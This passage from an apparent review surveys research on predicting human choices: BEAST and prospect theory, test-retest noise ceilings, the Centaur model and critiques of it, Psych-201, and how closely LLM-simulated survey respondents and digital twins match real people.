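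Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used the dataset to compare networks that had to follow the form of known theories with networks that had more freedom. The freest network predicted best. (They also looked for new theories in the networks, which is a separate matter from prediction.)

Even with this much data, theory still seems to help. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), Ori Plonsky and colleagues describe BEAST-GB, a hybrid that supplies the ideas behind BEAST to a learning method that builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. BEAST-GB won the 2018 tournament with a typical error of 7.5 points, compared with 8.4 for the updated BEAST. The gap was much larger in 2015, when BEAST was typically off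 by 9.9 points and the best standard method without any theory by 23. In a 2025 version of the paper, BEAST-GB also beat neural networks trained on large datasets, and it predicted choices in unfamiliar experiments more accurately than using choices from other experiments directly as predictions.

### Laboratory choices and online choices

If the networks had learned how people choose in general, a network trained on one group's choices should predict another group's. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* by swapping the test sets of choices13k and the 2015 tournament, which took place in university laboratories.

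| Model | Typical error, laboratory test | Typical error, online test |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained on BEAST, then laboratory choices** | 7 points | 17 points |
| **Pre-trained on BEAST, then online choices** | 12 points | 10 points |
| **Online choices only** | 14 points | 11 points |
| **Laboratory network with added noise** | 12 points | 12 points |

The online network was trained on over 10,000 problems, but it predicted laboratory choices less accurately than BEAST did. Thomas and colleagues traced much of the difference to gambles where one option is plainly better because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff. The share of people who chose the better option was nearly always between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, but ranged from 62% to 97% online.

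They suspected that online workers chose more haphazardly than laboratory participants. To test this, they adjusted the laboratory network's predictions by assuming that 27.6% of workers guessed and the rest were less decisive than laboratory participants. For example, if the network predicted that 95% of laboratory participants would take a gamble, the adjusted prediction was that 76% of workers would. This closed more than half of the gap on the online data. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they chose the amount of noise to match the online choices and few gambles appeared in both datasets.

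Both sets of labels accurately record what people chose. A company that wants to predict how hurried online workers behave should train its model on their choices. But a psychologist who takes choices13k as the truth about human attitudes to risk may also be modelling inattention, and collecting another 13,000 problems in the same way would not correct this.

### How complete is a theory?

A typical error of 10 points means little until we know how much of it a better model could remove. Fudenberg and colleagues divide the improvement a theory achieves by the improvement that is possible:

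$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{irreducible}}}$$

Each $E$ is an average error on new data. The naive rule gets 0% and a theory that leaves only irreducible error gets 100%.

In their main example, 179 students gave the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The naive rule predicted that everyone would name the lottery's expected value, and its mean squared error was 103.81. Prospect theory's was 67.38. To estimate the irreducible error, the researchers made a table of the average answer for each lottery and used it to predict held-out answers. The table contained no theory at all, and its error was 65.58. The completeness of prospect theory is therefore

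$$\frac{103.81 - 67.38}{103.81 - 65.58} = \frac{36.43}{38.23} \approx 95\%$$

Expected utility theory, with an error of 99.67, reaches only 11%. Almost all of prospect theory's error here comes from different answers to the same lottery, which no model can predict from the lottery alone. A model that also used information about each student could still do better.

Completeness varies widely between tasks. For people's first moves in unfamiliar games, a leading theory was wrong 49% of the time on one set of games and was 68% complete. On games where one move looked much better than the others, it was wrong 28% of the time and was 97% complete. The best theory of how people make up "random" coin tosses was only 24% complete. Machine learning can improve predictions most where completeness is low. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2025) reports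 that a neural network trained on over 90,000 choices in 2,400 games beat the leading theories.

The 95% score applies to the 50 lotteries tested, which all had just two outcomes, and prospect theory might do worse on more complicated ones. A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form* (2020) pairs completeness with a measure of how much a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (November 2026) scores all the versions of a theory, weighted by their probability, instead of only the one that fits best, so a theory that allows many badly fitting versions scores lower.

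The 95% figure is compatible with the tournament results, in which newer models cut prospect theory's squared error by almost half. Fudenberg and colleagues scored predictions of individual answers, whereas the tournaments scored predictions of group averages. *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models* (Sifar and Srivastava, 2022) calls the two results a paradox, though it acknowledges that they measure different things. In the lottery data, prospect theory's error exceeds that of the table of averages by 67.38 − 65.58 = 1.80. A model that predicted the true averages could therefore remove essentially all of prospect theory's error about groups, but less than 3% of its error about individuals.

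### People who answer the same gambles twice

In the study's original version, *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* (2020), Sifar and Srivastava measured how well people's choices predict their later choices on the same problems. They recruited 58 students at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur and used 60 problems from the 2010 tournament, each with a safe and a risky option of matching expected value. Every student answered 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the problems from the first week returned in the second and the other half in the third, mixed with new ones.

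The researchers then treated the repeated answers as a model's predictions of the original answers. The table compares them with the predictions of real models and includes scores published by the models' developers.

| Predictor | Choices predicted | Correlation of choice rates | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same students, one week later** | first week | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| **Same students, two weeks later** | first week | 0.67 | 0.25 |
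| **Prospect theory** | these students | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| **Prospect theory** | 2010 tournament | 0.85 to 0.86 | 0.43 to 0.51 |
| **2010 winner** | 2010 tournament | 0.92 to 0.94 | not reported |
| **BEAST** | its developers' data | 0.95 | not reported |

The published models appeared to predict people better than people predicted themselves. Sifar and Srivastava suspected overfitting, in which a model matches chance features of its data as well as real patterns. Teams that repeatedly adjust their models to climb a leaderboard can overfit without noticing. Since 0.78² is about 0.6, Sifar and Srivastava proposed that a realistic model should explain no more than about 60% of the variation in choice rates, and treated anything much better as suspect.

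In *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, they back this up with an equation. Let $a$ be the share of problems on which someone takes the risk both times and $d$ the share on which she plays safe both times. On the remaining shares, $b$ and $c$, she switches one way or the other. The four shares add up to 1. Observed agreement is $p_o = a + d$, and chance agreement is

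$$p_e = (a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)$$

Subtracting gives $p_o - p_e = 2(ad - bc)$. Since $1 - p_o = b + c$, the formula for kappa becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{2(ad-bc)}{2(ad-bc) + b + c} \quad\Rightarrow\quad b + c = 2(ad - bc)\left(\frac{1}{\kappa} - 1\right)$$

If a person takes the risk half the time in each session and has a kappa of 0.25, then $ad - bc$ is 0.0625 and $b + c$ is 0.375, so her choices differ between sessions on 37.5% of the problems. Sifar and Srivastava treat this kind of figure as a lower bound on any model's error.

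### Whether a repeat is a fair benchmark

The algebra is correct, but it gives only the error of predicting a person's choice from a single repeat of that choice. A model can do better by being more consistent than the person, as Richie and colleagues showed in simulations. If this person favors one option on every problem and chooses it 75% of the time, her two choices will differ on 37.5% of problems, which matches the observed rate. A model that always predicts the option she favors will be wrong only 25% of the time.

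She might instead toss a coin on three-quarters of the problems and always make the same choice on the rest. She would still contradict herself 37.5% of the time, and the best model would be wrong equally often. Across all patterns with this contradiction rate, the best model's error rate is between 25% and 37.5%. The contradiction rate is therefore an upper limit on that error, not a lower one.

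In the tournaments, prospect theory and BEAST used information about the gamble but none about the person choosing. Suppose half of the students choose a gamble 75% of the time and the other half choose it 25% of the time. A model based only on the population average predicts a choice rate of 50%. How well that prediction performs compared with a student's repeated choice depends on what the researcher is trying to predict.

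| Prediction | Model of the average | Same people's repeated choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice rate of 15 students, typical error** | 13 points | 16 points |
| **Each student's choice, share correct** | 50% | 62.5% |

The model predicts the group's average choices better than people's repeated answers do because its prediction contains no chance variation, while the repeated answers add their own to that in the original answers. It predicts each person's choice less well because it doesn't account for differences in individual preferences. This pattern can occur without any overfitting.

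The number of people matters as well. Each student saw only a random quarter of the problems in each set of repeats, so the choice rates rest on about 15 students per problem. If the differences between the sessions were due to chance alone, a model that knew the true choice rates would have a correlation with one session equal to the square root of the correlation between sessions. That gives 0.88 for the one-week repeats and 0.82 for the two-week repeats. Prospect theory's published scores are within this range. The winner's 0.94 is above it, but the ceiling rises with the size of the group and would be between 0.94 and 0.97 with four times as many people. (These ceilings are a little generous, since the same students answered both times and shared quirks that a model of the whole population couldn't know.)

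BEAST's 0.95 is even harder to compare with the Kanpur figures because it comes from a different kind of experiment, in which people faced each gamble many times and usually saw the results. Averaging many choices per person removes chance variation that remains when each person chooses only once.

Sifar and Srivastava's 2022 version of the study changes the main result, putting the correlation between sessions at about 0.85, the same as prospect theory's. This version appears to combine the two sets of repeats, which would double the number of students behind each choice rate. Doubling should raise correlations of 0.67 and 0.78 to about 0.80 and 0.88, so sample size could account for the whole change. The students' own kappa is now considerably higher than the model's. The model therefore predicts the group's choice rates as well as a repeat session does, but predicts individuals' choices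 less well, much as in the example.

Other results in the 2022 paper better support their suspicion of overfitting. When they fitted the 2010 winner to one session and tested it on the other, its correlation was about 10% lower and its squared error more than twice as high as when they fitted it to all the data. They also compared 16 influential models and found it very difficult to improve on simple expected utility theory when predicting the students' choice rates. Some of the newer models' extra precision may therefore be specific to the data they were built on, which agrees with what Thomas and colleagues found when they swapped laboratory and online choices.

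A second experiment by Sifar and Srivastava suggests that some inconsistency isn't random. In it, 47 people had to learn the odds by clicking on each option to see sample payoffs, then make a choice. The kappa between their choices in different sessions was 0.40 after one week and 0.32 after two. But it was between 0.73 and 0.78 on problems where the samples had shown almost the same difference in average payoff both times. Much of the inconsistency came from people seeing different samples in each session, and a model given those samples could have predicted many of the changes.

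## Large behavioural datasets: what Centaur and its successors predict

BEAST and prospect theory predict how people choose between gambles, but neither applies to learning a rule or remembering a list. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build one model for all such tasks. Their model, Centaur, is a large language model further trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses better than specialised models in nearly every comparison. Other researchers have since disputed how it makes these predictions and how far its success extends.

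### Ten million choices written out as text

The training data, Psych-101, contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The experiments include the gambles of choices13k, memory tests, games with slot machines, and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three objects. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text so that a language model could read them all in the same format.

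Each transcript covers one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and then going through the trials in order. In an example from Binz and colleagues, the player repeatedly chooses between slot machines B and C. She presses C and loses 8 points, presses B and gets nothing, then presses B again and wins a point.

Centaur started as Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training raised the probability that the model assigned to each response a person gave. The model used the rest of the transcript, including the instructions and payoffs, as context but was not trained to predict it.

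The original parameters stayed fixed. Beside each large grid of parameters $W$, the researchers added two thin grids, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and trained only those:

$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

Here $X$ is the input to that part of the model, $Y$ is its output, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. If $W$ has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. With the width of 8 used for Centaur, $L_1$ and $L_2$ together hold only 128,000. Over the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of its original size, and training took about five days on one processor. Most of Centaur's knowledge of language and the world therefore comes from Llama's earlier training.

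### New participants and altered experiments

The researchers kept back 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing. Their score was the negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response on trial $t$, and $T$ is the number of responses. Lower is better. A coin toss between two options scores 0.69, and a model that is always certain and always right scores 0. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58 and the specialised cognitive models 0.56. Converted back into probabilities, this means that Centaur typically gave the actual response a 64% chance, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur won in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a cognitive model.

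Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person and test it on that person's later trials, but in this comparison each cognitive model had one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Centaur had no parameters for individuals either, but it could use everything the person had done so far to adjust its predictions.

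A further test by Binz and colleagues suggests that this history greatly improves Centaur's predictions. On choices13k, and in an experiment about taking money now or later, Centaur scored well above the noise ceiling they had estimated, which was possible because their estimate ignored anything a person's earlier responses might reveal. When they gave Centaur each problem without the rest of the session, it only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half of the estimated ceiling. Centaur's lead in these two experiments therefore came from the person's earlier responses, not from a better general account of how people weigh risk or delay.

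Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the negative log-likelihoods, which can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tasks have different numbers of possible responses.

| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Magic carpets** | the cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
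| **Maggie's farm** | three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| **Logical reasoning** | the whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The magic-carpet experiment is a version of the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards. In the usual version, the player picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. She can repeat the choice that led to treasure last time, or work out which planet each ship usually flies to. Centaur's training data included the spaceship version but not the magic-carpet version.

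The cognitive model is probably better than its result on Maggie's farm suggests. It scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options. But the researchers had fitted it to a game with two options and kept the same parameters, which is not how it would normally be used. The game was also less new to Centaur than it sounds, since Psych-101 includes similar games with more than three options.

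The logic problems, taken from a law school admission exam, were the hardest test because the researchers had deliberately left all logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Centaur still improved on Llama, though there was no cognitive model to compare it with. It also clearly beat Llama in five of six further experiments, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games, and about equalled it in the sixth.

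Fine-tuning may not be necessary for such results. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) let language models with no special training on the two-step task look up information about its structure. Some of them fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, which is one of the paper's reasons for denying that a good fit makes Centaur a theory of cognition.

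### Whether Centaur reads the task or only the choices

Someone who has pressed the same key five times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the experiment is about. A model could use habits like this to predict choices without learning anything about gambling, memory or reasoning. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested whether Centaur does this by separating the description of the task from the record of choices. Centaur beat the specialised cognitive models even when its input didn't include the task. It underperformed on other tasks when they removed the record of choices.

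Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further by giving Centaur false instructions. They used the four tasks on which it had done best. In one, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens, pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it. The points they get teach them which trees grow well in each garden. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways.

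- They deleted the instructions but kept the account of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the choices, leaving a bare string of key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Without instructions, or with the false ones, Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. But on every task, it did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Testing on new participants would not expose this. Ding told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that overfitting may go undetected when the training and test data contain the same shortcuts.

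The bare key presses are good evidence that choices alone carry a lot of information in some experiments. The false instructions are weaker evidence, because the transcript still showed a person pressing both keys, depending on the tree, after the order to output J. A reader who understood every word would expect that person to keep ignoring the order. If Centaur had predicted J every time, its output would have matched the instruction but predicted the person badly. Deleting the instructions has a similar problem, because the account of each trial describes the tree and what the player won or lost, which is enough to work out most of the task.

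Four tasks in each study is also a small sample out of 160 experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a much wider test in August 2026. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in nearly the same way as Centaur, and removed parts of the transcripts step by step for eight of them. In the second step, they masked the content but kept the shape of each sentence, so that "a small white triangle" became something like "a shape" and a payoff became "some points". For each step they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

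$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

Guessing among $k$ options scores $\ln k$, which is about 0.69 for two options. Suppose a model scores 0.49 on a two-option task, 0.20 better than guessing. If an altered transcript worsens its score to 0.59, then $R$ is 0.5, because half of the advantage is left. If the score worsens to 0.74, $R$ is −0.25 and the model's predictions are worse than guessing. The table gives averages over 27 experiments.

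| What the model could read | Advantage kept | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Full transcript** | 1.00 | |
| **No instructions** | 0.84 | 12.5% |
| **Stimuli and feedback masked as well** | −0.12 | 75.7% |
| **Only the choices and a list of possible responses** | −0.26 | 11.7% |

If choices alone were enough, the last row would be close to 1. Oh and Gobet can therefore reject the strongest version of the claim that the models rely on shortcuts, at least on average across many experiments. Most of what these models learned depends on what the participants saw and what happened after they responded.

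The 75.7%, however, measures how heavily these models rely on stimuli and feedback, not how much a person's choices reveal about her next one. None of the models had been trained on masked transcripts, and part of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar text. A score below chance means that a model made confident predictions that turned out wrong. A model trained from the start on only key presses could learn to do at least as well as guessing, and perhaps much better.

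Some of the criticism also remains valid. Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, as Liu and Ding had found. This hardly matters for predicting someone halfway through a familiar experiment, but many psychologists run experiments in which two groups get the same trials and different instructions. A model that mostly ignores instructions would tend to predict no difference between the groups. Xie and Zhu's result from choices alone also held up on the two tasks where they had found it, though it didn't extend to the average experiment. Oh and Gobet tested masking on their own models, the largest of which is a fifth the size of Centaur, so they have shown what this kind of training produces but not what Centaur itself does.

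Oh and Gobet then tested whether the models respond to the order of trials only when it matters, by shuffling earlier trials 50 times and measuring how much the next prediction changed. In the odd-one-out task, each set of three objects is independent of the last, so the order should not matter, and the fine-tuned models' predictions barely changed. In an experiment about choosing between money now and money later, each offer depends on the person's previous answer, and there the predictions did change. This fits the view that the models pick up regularities that the experiments really contain. However, Oh and Gobet had only one suitable task in which order should not matter, because most experiments in Psych-101 depend on the order of the trials.

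### When the model plays by itself

In all of these tests, the model predicted one response and then received the person's actual response. A researcher who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone has no real responses to supply, so the model has to predict each response with its own earlier choices in the transcript.

Namazova and colleagues show why a model that accurately predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones may still fail to simulate their behaviour. In their example, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the payout rates swap halfway through a game of 100 trials. If a player stays with the first machine for 55 trials and then moves to the second for the remaining 45, a rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 out of 99 predictions right. But a simulation that uses this rule to play the game never changes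 machines.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur 32 times at temperature 1. In some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to switch between the two at random. Llama made worse predictions than Centaur but adapted better to the swap. The benchmark was a simple learning formula rather than a group of people, so the comparison with people is less direct, although people do normally change machines several trials after such a swap.

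The other two experiments had human data. In the horizon task, players follow instructions for four trials and then get either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the game itself, it didn't explore more with six choices than with one, and its choices didn't improve over the six trials as people's do. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, players have to discover whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur, which had not been trained on this test, made many more errors than people, both by sticking to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

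Binz and colleagues had let Centaur play freely too, with better results. In the horizon task, it earned 54.1 points on average, while people earned 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In the two-step task, some of its runs repeated whatever had paid off, some learned where each spaceship went, and others mixed the two, much as people do. In another experiment, people had to guess the moves of either a human or an artificial player. Centaur guessed the human's moves 64% of the time and the artificial player's 35% of the time. People had also been worse at guessing the artificial player's moves.

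The two accounts of the horizon task are hard to reconcile. Binz and colleagues compared total points and an estimate of how much a player values information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices from trial to trial. A model can match people's average score without learning at the same pace. But both groups were looking for exploration, and they disagree about whether Centaur explores like a person. Until someone resolves this disagreement, researchers who want to use simulated players should first check that they reproduce the particular effect under study.

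One likely reason for the failures is that Centaur learned only from transcripts of real people. Once it makes a choice that a person wouldn't make, the transcript no longer resembles its training data, and its next choice may be even stranger. More transcripts of the same kind would not necessarily fix this.

O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues had tested Centaur beyond human limits. The model could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), a blog post, quotes Bowers's conclusion that the model can't be trusted to generalise beyond its training data.

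Psych-101 includes a test of memory for digits, and Centaur predicts people's answers on it better than the specialised model does. But the transcripts come from people, so they include no data on lists that no person would attempt. The digits also stay in the model's input, and nothing in its design limits its recall of them. Centaur has therefore learned what people do within the range that experimenters have tested, but it lacks the limits that cause people to behave that way.

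### Small models, and experiments of a new kind

If Centaur needed all 70 billion parameters to predict people, that would suggest that human behaviour contains a great deal of subtle structure. Oh and Gobet found that it needs far fewer, at least for experiments that the model already knows. Their fourteen models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. With additions of the same width as Centaur's, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.523 on new participants, compared with 0.524 for the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur. With wider additions, 0.6 billion parameters were enough. (These scores cover a different selection of tasks from the 0.44 that Binz and colleagues reported.)

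The next table covers the eight models that are easiest to compare. The new experiments are 18 studies from Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101.

| | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| **Best fine-tuned model** | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| **Worst fine-tuned model** | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| **Best model without fine-tuning** | 0.647 | 0.869 |

On familiar experiments, fine-tuning improved the score by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters improved it by only 0.019. Adding participants didn't help much either, as the last doubling of the training data improved the largest model's score by 0.008. Since models of such different sizes score nearly the same, Oh and Gobet think the models may be close to the noise ceiling for these tasks, and propose using their scores to estimate it. They acknowledge that Psych-101 may instead contain structure that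 this method of training can't extract.

The differences widened again on new experiments, where larger models did clearly better, with no sign of levelling off. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best ordinary model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. A psychologist running an unfamiliar kind of experiment would therefore have got better predictions from an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters than from most of the small models trained on human choices.

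Adding variety to the training data might help more than adding people. Oh and Gobet couldn't test this, because even their smallest training set included participants from all 160 experiments. Adding people to Psych-101 also wouldn't let a model learn whether someone who gambles boldly also explores boldly, because the dataset doesn't track individuals across experiments.

### Psych-201 and the cost of training an assistant

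Binz, Akata and colleagues released Psych-201 in May 2026 with their paper *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The dataset contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many participants as Psych-101. Researchers from many laboratories contributed data, including data from studies of children and comparisons between countries.

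The paper compares language models before and after post-training. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons step by step or interprets images. The researchers scored models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) on how well they predicted the behaviour of participants in Psych-201. The base model predicted better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison.

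The loss, measured as Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that process images. These effects are small, but not trivial compared with Centaur's improvement over Llama on new participants, where $d$ was 0.20.

Overconfidence alone does not explain why post-trained models predict people's choices worse than base models do. Suppose that 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a 70% chance scores 0.61, while a model that gives it a 99% chance scores 1.39, more than twice as bad. But both models rate A the most likely choice, so their top predictions are equally accurate, at 70%. Post-trained models' top predictions were less accurate than base models', which means that post-training also changes which response a model rates most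 likely.

The losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learned human habits and errors from people's writing, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

The loss is also growing. For models trained to follow instructions, $d$ was 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people. Newer models therefore seem to contain more knowledge of human behaviour, but the versions that most people use, and most researchers use as stand-ins for participants, have lost more of it. The study covers only models with public weights, and the developers of the leading commercial assistants generally don't release the base models needed for the same comparison.

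Post-training doesn't have to have this effect. Centaur is also a post-trained model, but it was trained to match what people did, whether or not they were right. On Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, it fitted people better than it had before that training (average $d$ = 0.28, standard error 0.10). This is more encouraging than Oh and Gobet's result with small models, but the two studies used different comparisons. Most of the small models failed to beat the best ordinary model of any kind, which is a harder test than improving on the same model before training.

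Binz and colleagues also tried to improve predictions by adding a short interview before each transcript, with details such as the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire results. This made almost no difference, with $d$ between −0.02 and 0.02. It didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour. The winning team in the Learning With Disagreements competition had likewise gained almost nothing from demographic details.

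The transcripts in Psych-201 already contain a person's earlier responses, so the interview could only help by adding information missing from those responses. After fifty trials, a player's choices are probably a better guide to how cautious she is than her age or nationality. The models also had not been trained on how such details relate to behaviour in experiments. Psych-201 records these details for many of its participants, so researchers could now train a model to use them.

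## Simulated respondents compared with the people they stand for

The models that Binz and colleagues tested on Psych-201 could read each person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Pollsters and market researchers usually have no such record. They want to know how people will answer a new question, and they can give a language model only a description of who those people are.

The prompt, which is the text given to the model, contains the description, the question and an instruction to answer as that person would. The simplest descriptions give a few demographic facts, such as that the person is a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio. Researchers call a group of respondents simulated in this way a silicon sample. A digital twin represents one real person and usually draws on much more information. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset for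 building twins. To create it, 2,058 Americans each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Because each twin represents a real person, researchers can ask both a new question and compare the answers.

### What an accuracy of 85% means

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans for a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer, covering their life story and their views on subjects such as race and policing. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave each transcript to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and had it fill in the survey as that person.

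The model picked the participant's answer 68.85% of the time. Participants repeated their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get what they call normalised accuracy:

$$\frac{68.85}{81.25} \approx 0.85$$

The division makes sense, because a model shouldn't be penalized for missing answers that people themselves change within two weeks. But 0.85 sounds closer to perfect than it is, because it isn't compared with how well a model could do with no information about the person. Park and colleagues made that comparison in November 2026, when they repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic.

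| Source of the predicted answers | Matches with the person | Divided by the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| **Most common answer to each question** | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| **Simulation from demographic facts** | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| **Simulation from the interview** | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| **Simulation from interview and other survey answers** | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| **Same person two weeks later** | 79.5% | 1.00 |

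A rule that gives everyone the most popular answer scores 0.75. If we measure from that baseline, as Fudenberg and colleagues did for theories of choice, simulations based on the interview cover half the distance to people's own consistency, those based on the interview and survey together cover two-thirds, and those based on demographic facts cover about 5%. The richer simulations clearly capture something about individuals, though less than the headline figure suggests. As with repeated gambles, people's own consistency isn't a hard limit on the score.

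Some of this knowledge comes directly from the interviews, which contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

The interviews did not help the models predict behaviour in five economic games, where participants decided whether to keep real money, share it or trust a stranger with it. None of the prompted simulations came closer to people's choices than predicting the average choice for everyone, while the choices people made when they played again came much closer. Either a two-hour interview reveals little about how someone will act in such games, or the models can't yet extract that information.

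Three of the researchers, including Park, later co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but made the 2026 revisions afterwards.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

Researchers can also run experiments on a silicon sample. Some simulated participants read one version of a message and others read another, and the difference between their average answers is the predicted effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 for 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as the correlation for people's forecasts.

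*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the published version, confirms the main result on a slightly different set of 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which each compare many interventions, but still about as high as for experts' pooled forecasts.

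GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't measure. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15, the correlation is still 1. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran on their own participants, even the best-informed simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those built from demographics by 8.2. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a researcher who planned a study using a simulated effect 4.9 times too large would recruit one twenty-fourth of the people she needed, for example 100 instead of 2,400.

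The model is therefore more useful for choosing which of several messages to test than for predicting how much any of them will achieve.

### Twins on questions they have not seen

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much harder test of individual prediction in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which *Science Advances* published in September 2026. They invited the people in Toubia and colleagues' dataset to join 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The subjects ranged from privacy and luxury goods to hiring by algorithm. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, each person's earlier answers and had it complete the same studies in the role of that person's digital twin.

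The researchers compared the twins with the people they stand for on 164 outcomes. They measured the gap between each twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. They also measured the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people with high scores also had high scores. The table converts these gaps into points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Information in the prompt | Average miss | Correlation with the person |
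|---|---|---|
| **None, random answers** | 2.2 points | 0.001 |
| **None, model's own guess** | 1.6 points | 0.080 |
| **14 demographic facts** | 1.5 points | 0.145 |
| **Over 500 earlier answers** | 1.5 points | 0.197 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers made its predictions no more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, and only slightly more accurate than giving it no information. The answers did raise the correlation to 0.2, which is still weak. Peng and colleagues show how correlation can rise without accuracy improving, using the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic simulation might answer 3 for both, while their digital twins might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

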